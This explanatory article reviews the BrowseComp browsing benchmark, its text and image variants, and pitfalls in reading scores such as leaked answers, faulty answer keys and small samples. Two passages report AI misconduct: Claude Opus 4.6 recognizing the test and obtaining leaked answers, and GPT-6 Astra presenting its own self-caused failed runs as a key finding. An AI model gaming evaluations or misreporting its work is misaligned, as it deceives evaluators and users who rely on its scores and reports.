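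GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 questions with search and 52.5%, or 42 questions, without it. Fewer than 42 of the questions kept their original wording, so memorizing the original questions and answers can't fully explain the score without search. The model may also have known the underlying facts or inferred answers from the clues. Either way, much of the 85.0% doesn't depend on searching.

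BrowseComp-Plus is the best choice for comparing retrievers or harnesses, and for cheap runs that other teams can repeat. The ClimbMix version leaves the strongest models more room for improvement, but it has 80 questions, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about eight points. None of these versions tests how an agent handles a commercial search engine or a page that won't load, so a team that plans to use its agent on the live web should test it there too.

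### BrowseComp-VL and MM-BrowseComp: questions with images

Real searches sometimes start from a photograph or depend on a visual detail that no caption mentions. In 2025, researchers added images to BrowseComp-style questions in two ways.

Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *WebWatcher*, generated BrowseComp-VL automatically. Their software followed links between web pages to write a text question, then replaced one name with a reference to a picture. In an invented example, a question about who designed the lens of a named lighthouse might instead ask about "the lighthouse in the picture". The software discarded questions that still gave the name away, and GPT-4o screened out images that didn't fit.

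The test has 199 questions at Level 1, where the other names remain explicit, and 200 at Level 2, where vague descriptions replace names and dates. A grader model marks the answers. WebWatcher, the team's own agent, scored highest, with 28.4% on Level 1 and 25.0% on Level 2. The published average of 27.0% gives Level 1 more weight than its share of the questions, so comparing agents level by level is safer.

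An agent may need the image in a BrowseComp-VL question only at the start. It might identify the lighthouse with a reverse image search, which finds other pages showing the same picture. After that, it needs only ordinary text searches. Text searches made up 62% of WebWatcher's tool calls on this test.

MM-BrowseComp has 224 handwritten questions that are meant to be unanswerable from text alone. Of these, 122 include an image, according to *VSearcher* (2026), a paper on training image-search agents. Agents may also need to find images during the search and read the answer from them. The scoring uses both the final answer and a checklist of reasoning steps, which helps to expose lucky guesses.

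The main complaint about MM-BrowseComp is that its key evidence often sits in videos or special files that an agent's tools can't open. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) and *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), which introduce newer image tests, both raise this objection. A low score may then reflect a missing tool more than poor searching, so MM-BrowseComp is better suited to agents that can open such files.

### Newer tests with images

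| Test | Questions | Best result at publication | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch-Plus | 311 | 36.0% | small visual details that guide the search |
| BrowseComp-V³ | 300 | 39.1% | evidence that public search tools can reach |
| VisSearch-Bench | 204 | 26.5% | comparisons across many images |

Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026) designed the tasks in *MMSearch-Plus* to block text-only shortcuts. They found that agents often failed to locate the right web page or confused events that looked alike.

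On BrowseComp-V³, people with PhD-level expertise solved 68.0% of the questions with up to 30 minutes for each, while GPT-5.2-Thinking, the best model tested, solved 39.1%. On the original BrowseComp, the best agents outperform people, solving over 90% of the questions compared with about 30%. BrowseComp-V³ also measures progress through expert-checked sub-goals. Gemini 3 Pro completed 62% of the sub-goals but answered only 23% of the questions correctly, so it often completed most of the steps but missed something essential.

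*VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) goes further by requiring agents to connect several images. An agent might have to find every work in a catalogue that has a certain visual feature, which means inspecting each one. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 25.5%.

Vision alone doesn't explain the gap between that score and Kimi K3's 91.2% on BrowseComp. Wu and colleagues allowed at most 30 rounds of searching and 20 images per task, a much smaller budget than those used for the top BrowseComp scores. Many tasks also require a complete list, and one missing item makes the whole answer wrong. On tasks about sets of objects, GPT-5.5 got 44% of the intermediate results right but only 9% of the full answers.

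Wu and colleagues also measured how much the image tools contributed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 46 of the 204 tasks correctly with every tool, and 25 when it could see the images in the question but search only for text. It therefore got more than half as many right without image search, even though the test was designed to limit how much text search could help.

BrowseComp-V³ is a sensible default for testing image search because its evidence is accessible and its human baseline gives the scores a point of comparison. VisSearch-Bench is better suited to agents that must compare many pictures, such as those searching museum or product catalogues. BrowseComp-VL is most useful as a quick check that an agent can work out the right text search from a picture.

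## How to judge a reported score

Leaked answers can raise a BrowseComp score, and mistakes in the answer key can lower it. Chance can move it by a point or two either way. A reader comparing two agents has to allow for all three and check whether the agents ran under similar conditions.

### Leaked answers

OpenAI asked people not to post the questions, but Allabadi and colleagues print a complete one in their paper, and other papers name reference answers when they discuss why an agent failed. A browsing agent that searches for a question's clues may find one of these papers.

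Anthropic has measured the effect of leaked answers on one model's score. In a March 2026 correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that improved checking software had flagged 11 answers in the multi-agent run as unintended solutions. According to an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents (2026), the model had recognized the test and obtained the answers in some runs. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

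In the best single-agent run, the software flagged three answers that an earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had done the same with all 11 flagged answers in the multi-agent run, that score would have dropped to 85.94%. A rerun is fairer when the model could have found the answer on its own, but marking flagged answers wrong takes less computing and is more cautious. A company that corrects its scores should explain which method it used.

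Correcting for leaks lowered the score by only 0.24 points, which suggests that leaks explain little of the rise from 2% to above 90%. But the correction covers only the leaks that Anthropic detected, and the company's first check missed some.

A blocklist, which stops an agent from opening certain pages, works against leaks that someone has already found, and it works best alongside a review of what the agent did. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic applied a blocklist to both the search tool and the page reader. A second model then reviewed every transcript, people checked the ones it flagged, and confirmed cases counted as wrong answers. A later check still found three more cases.

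A blocklist can only stop leaks that someone has already listed, and new copies can appear at any time. Blocking whole sites would catch more copies, but it would also remove pages that an agent needs for legitimate searches. A blocklist also can't remove an answer that a model learned in training. Opus 4.6's public training data runs to May 2025, a month after OpenAI released BrowseComp, and the training data of newer models probably includes more pages about the test.

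A run without web access shows roughly how many questions a model can answer unaided, but not how many of those answers it memorized. A team that uses a fixed set of documents can at least check them systematically for leaks. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues excluded questions that appeared in their document collection, a check that nobody can make across the live web.

### Wrong and non-unique answers

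A question writer who starts from a known answer can confirm that it fits every clue, but can't easily confirm that no other answer does. That would mean checking every other candidate, which is the long search the question is designed to require.

Take the invented film question again, with 5,000 candidate films and three clues. If each clue fits one film in 20, and the clues are unrelated, the expected number of other films that fit all three is

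$$4{,}999 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^3 \approx 0.62$$

The chance that at least one other film fits is then 46%. A fourth clue of the same kind cuts it to 3%, but a set of 1,266 such questions would still contain about 39 faulty ones. Writers rarely know how common each property is, and related clues rule out fewer candidates than they appear to.

The difficulty checks may have increased the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every model will fail to match it, so the question looks hard and stays in the test. If 3% of draft questions had wrong answers and all of them passed the checks, while only half of the other questions did, nearly 6% of the final set would have wrong answers.

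Chen and colleagues found problems with OpenAI's test while building BrowseComp-Plus. They describe some question-answer pairs as "inherently flawed", and others as having several valid answers or an unclear answer format. They also removed 42 questions (3.3% of the original test) that ask for distances on Google Maps. Those questions aren't faulty, but an agent without a mapping tool may struggle with them.

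Some errors survived that filtering. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each question into separate requirements and had a model label each requirement as supported, contradicted or not found for every proposed answer. This led them to ten confirmed errors in a sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Some reference answers failed to meet a requirement, and some questions had more than one fully supported answer.

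Ten errors in 200 questions is a rate of 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%. The original test didn't go through BrowseComp-Plus's extra human checking, so its error rate may well be higher. BrowseComp-ZH dropped more than a quarter of its remaining questions as ambiguous, although its question writers may have produced more ambiguous questions to begin with.

If 5% of BrowseComp's questions are faulty, an agent that always found a valid answer would still lose points. It would score about 95% if all the faulty questions had wrong reference answers, or about 97.5% if they all had two valid answers, since it would match the listed one about half the time. At its best score of 93.3%, Claude Mythos 5 missed about 85 questions, and faulty questions could account for many of those misses. A future score of 98% or 99% would be a reason to look for leaked answers.

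Other popular tests have turned out to contain many more errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, were broken. Coding tasks break in different ways, so that figure doesn't apply to BrowseComp, but a similar audit of BrowseComp would help show how much further scores can rise.

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference answer is wrong, because the evidence may be on a page that the search tool missed or that has since gone offline. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ruled out a candidate only when they found a fact showing which clue it failed, because a failed search "establishes neither inclusion nor exclusion". Missing evidence is still a useful warning when an agent has to choose among answers. When Zhao and colleagues treated requirements with no evidence as if they were supported,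 GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 50.5%.

### What counts as wrong

*ArcticSwarm* (2026), a paper on multi-agent research, breaks down the 335 questions that GPT-5 got wrong in a run on the full test. The last column shows how often the reference answer clearly appeared in the record of the agent's search.

| Type of failure | Questions | Share of the full test | Answer in the search record |
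|---|---|---|---|
| A definite wrong answer | 169 | 13.3% | 64% |
| No definite answer | 106 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Near miss | 30 | 2.4% | 80% |
| Refusal before any search | 30 | 2.4% | 13% |

Near misses include spelling variants and dates off by up to five years. A lenient grader who accepted them could add up to 2.4 points to the score, though many are wrong. Refusals lower the score by another 2.4 points, which reflects the model's safety training more than its ability to search.

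In 58% of all the failures, the correct answer appeared in the record. The agent had often retrieved the right name and then failed to recognize it. The 58% comes from a text match, so it doesn't show whether the page also gave the agent a reason to choose that name.

An answer of "I couldn't find it" also counts the same in the score as a confident error. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a paper on how websites could serve AI agents, 33 of one agent's 63 failures on BrowseComp-Plus questions were non-answers. Most users would much prefer a non-answer to a wrong answer, so it helps to know how many of an agent's failures were of each kind.

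The grader model seems to add little error when answers are clear. Zhao and colleagues hand-checked 200 graded answers from several search tests and disagreed with the grader once.

### Small leads and small samples

If the questions are a sample of all the similar questions that OpenAI's writers could have produced, a score *p* on *n* questions has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

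A score of 90% on 1,266 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The margin for the gap between two such scores is larger, about 2.3 points, because both scores are uncertain, so a one-point lead means little. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (92.2%), Kimi K3.1 Pro (92.1%) and GPT-6 Astra (91.5%) are effectively tied.

Since both agents answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can give a clearer result than comparing their overall scores. Suppose one scores 91% and the other 90%, a gap of 13 questions. If exactly one agent is right on 33 questions, and the first agent wins those by 23 to 10, two equally good agents would split at least that unevenly less than 5% of the time. If they differ on 73 questions and the split is 43 to 30, the probability is about one in six. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a company that claims a narrow lead should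 publish its results for each question.

Samples are much less precise. Running an agent on all 1,266 questions is expensive, so some researchers use 200 or fewer.

| System | Questions | Score | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent at 90% on the full test | 1,266 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| BrowseMaster | 200 | 30% | 24% to 36% |
| ODR+ on BrowseComp-Small | 60 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Three other systems on BrowseComp-Small | 60 | 0% | 0% to 6% |

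In *BrowseMaster*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested their agent on 200 random questions and listed its score of 30.0% beside other systems' published scores. With a margin of error of 6.4 points, the agent has a clear lead over WebSailor's 12.0%. They also present it as the first open agent to pass 30%, but the margin is too large to establish that. They used a different grader model from OpenAI's. On 200 Chinese questions, they report a lead of about four points over OpenAI's Deep Research, which is well within the margin of error for that comparison.

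BrowseComp-Small is a 120-question subset that Allabadi and colleagues made for university labs with small budgets. They used 60 questions to develop their agent, ODR+, and kept the other 60 for the final test. ODR+ answered six of the test questions correctly, while an earlier open agent and commercial systems from Anthropic and Google answered none correctly. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

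Splitting the questions this way also guards against tuning an agent to the test. ODR+ scored 20% on the development questions and 10% on the others, a gap that could be due to chance or tuning. Most companies report one score on the whole set, and some also use it to choose their settings. Anthropic turned off Opus 4.6's thinking mode for BrowseComp because the model scored better without it, and OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's best result at any effort setting. Picking the best of several runs favours lucky ones. If repeated runs typically vary by half a point, the best of five will score about 0.6 points above the average.

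A small sample is good enough when the effect is large. Zhao and colleagues used 200 questions because of the cost, and their method raised GPT-5-mini's score from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. The smaller differences they report are less convincing. With four attempts, their method scored 60.5% and best-of-N scored 59.5%, a difference of two questions.

### Unequal conditions

The harness can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models. Before comparing two scores, a reader should be able to find these details for both:

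- which version of the test the team used, how many questions it ran, and whether it corrected any answers;
- how many agents worked on each question, how many attempts they made, and how the system chose a final answer;
- the limits on tokens, steps and time, and the effort or thinking setting;
- the search engine, page reader and other tools, and the date of the run;
- how the agent managed its context, including the length at which it summarized or deleted earlier steps;
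- the grader model and its instructions, and how it treated refusals and non-answers;
- the blocklist, and what happened to answers that a review flagged;
- whether the score is from one run, an average, or the best of several.

Anthropic gives many of these details for Opus 4.6. The single agent could use up to 10 million tokens and condensed its context at 50,000 tokens. In the multi-agent run, the coordinator had no search tools and a limit of 1 million tokens, and each subagent had a 200,000-token context window. The multi-agent system scored 2.8 points higher, but the runs differed so much that the extra agents may not account for the whole gain. Anthropic doesn't name the search engine or the grader model in its section on BrowseComp.

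Testing models under identical settings can be unfair, because a harness built for one model may lower another's score. People choosing a finished product should care most about its score in its own harness, at a price they would pay. To choose a model to build on, a developer needs to compare models in the same harness, preferably the developer's own.

### What the test leaves out

Even a clean, precise score measures only part of what people want from a research assistant. BrowseComp questions have one short answer, so an agent doesn't have to write a long report or explain why two good sources disagree. Unlike most everyday questions, they are chains of obscure clues. They are also fully specified, whereas a real user may not know exactly what to ask for.

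Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models by the standards they would apply to an employee. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra, which scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, met 65% of the requirements on average and tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1.

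Newer models had not closed the gap by November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the employee standard.

An agent that scores 91.5% on BrowseComp has fully answered more than nine questions in ten, but an agent that meets 65% of Epoch's requirements may not have finished a single task, since a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a kind of error that no BrowseComp question would expose. It set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

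Epoch's tests are also limited because they cover a few tasks from one organization, and some, such as graphic design, have little to do with searching. Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Like OpenAI's difficulty checks, that choice makes the models look weaker on the remaining tasks.

Open-ended work takes a lot of effort to grade, and experts can disagree about what makes a good report. BrowseComp avoids most of these problems by asking for answers that a grader can check in seconds, so other teams can repeat a run and dispute individual results. It also isolates searching, a skill that research depends on. If an agent that writes weak reports scores 20%, poor searching is a likely reason. If it scores 90%, its developers should look first at how it judges and uses what it finds.
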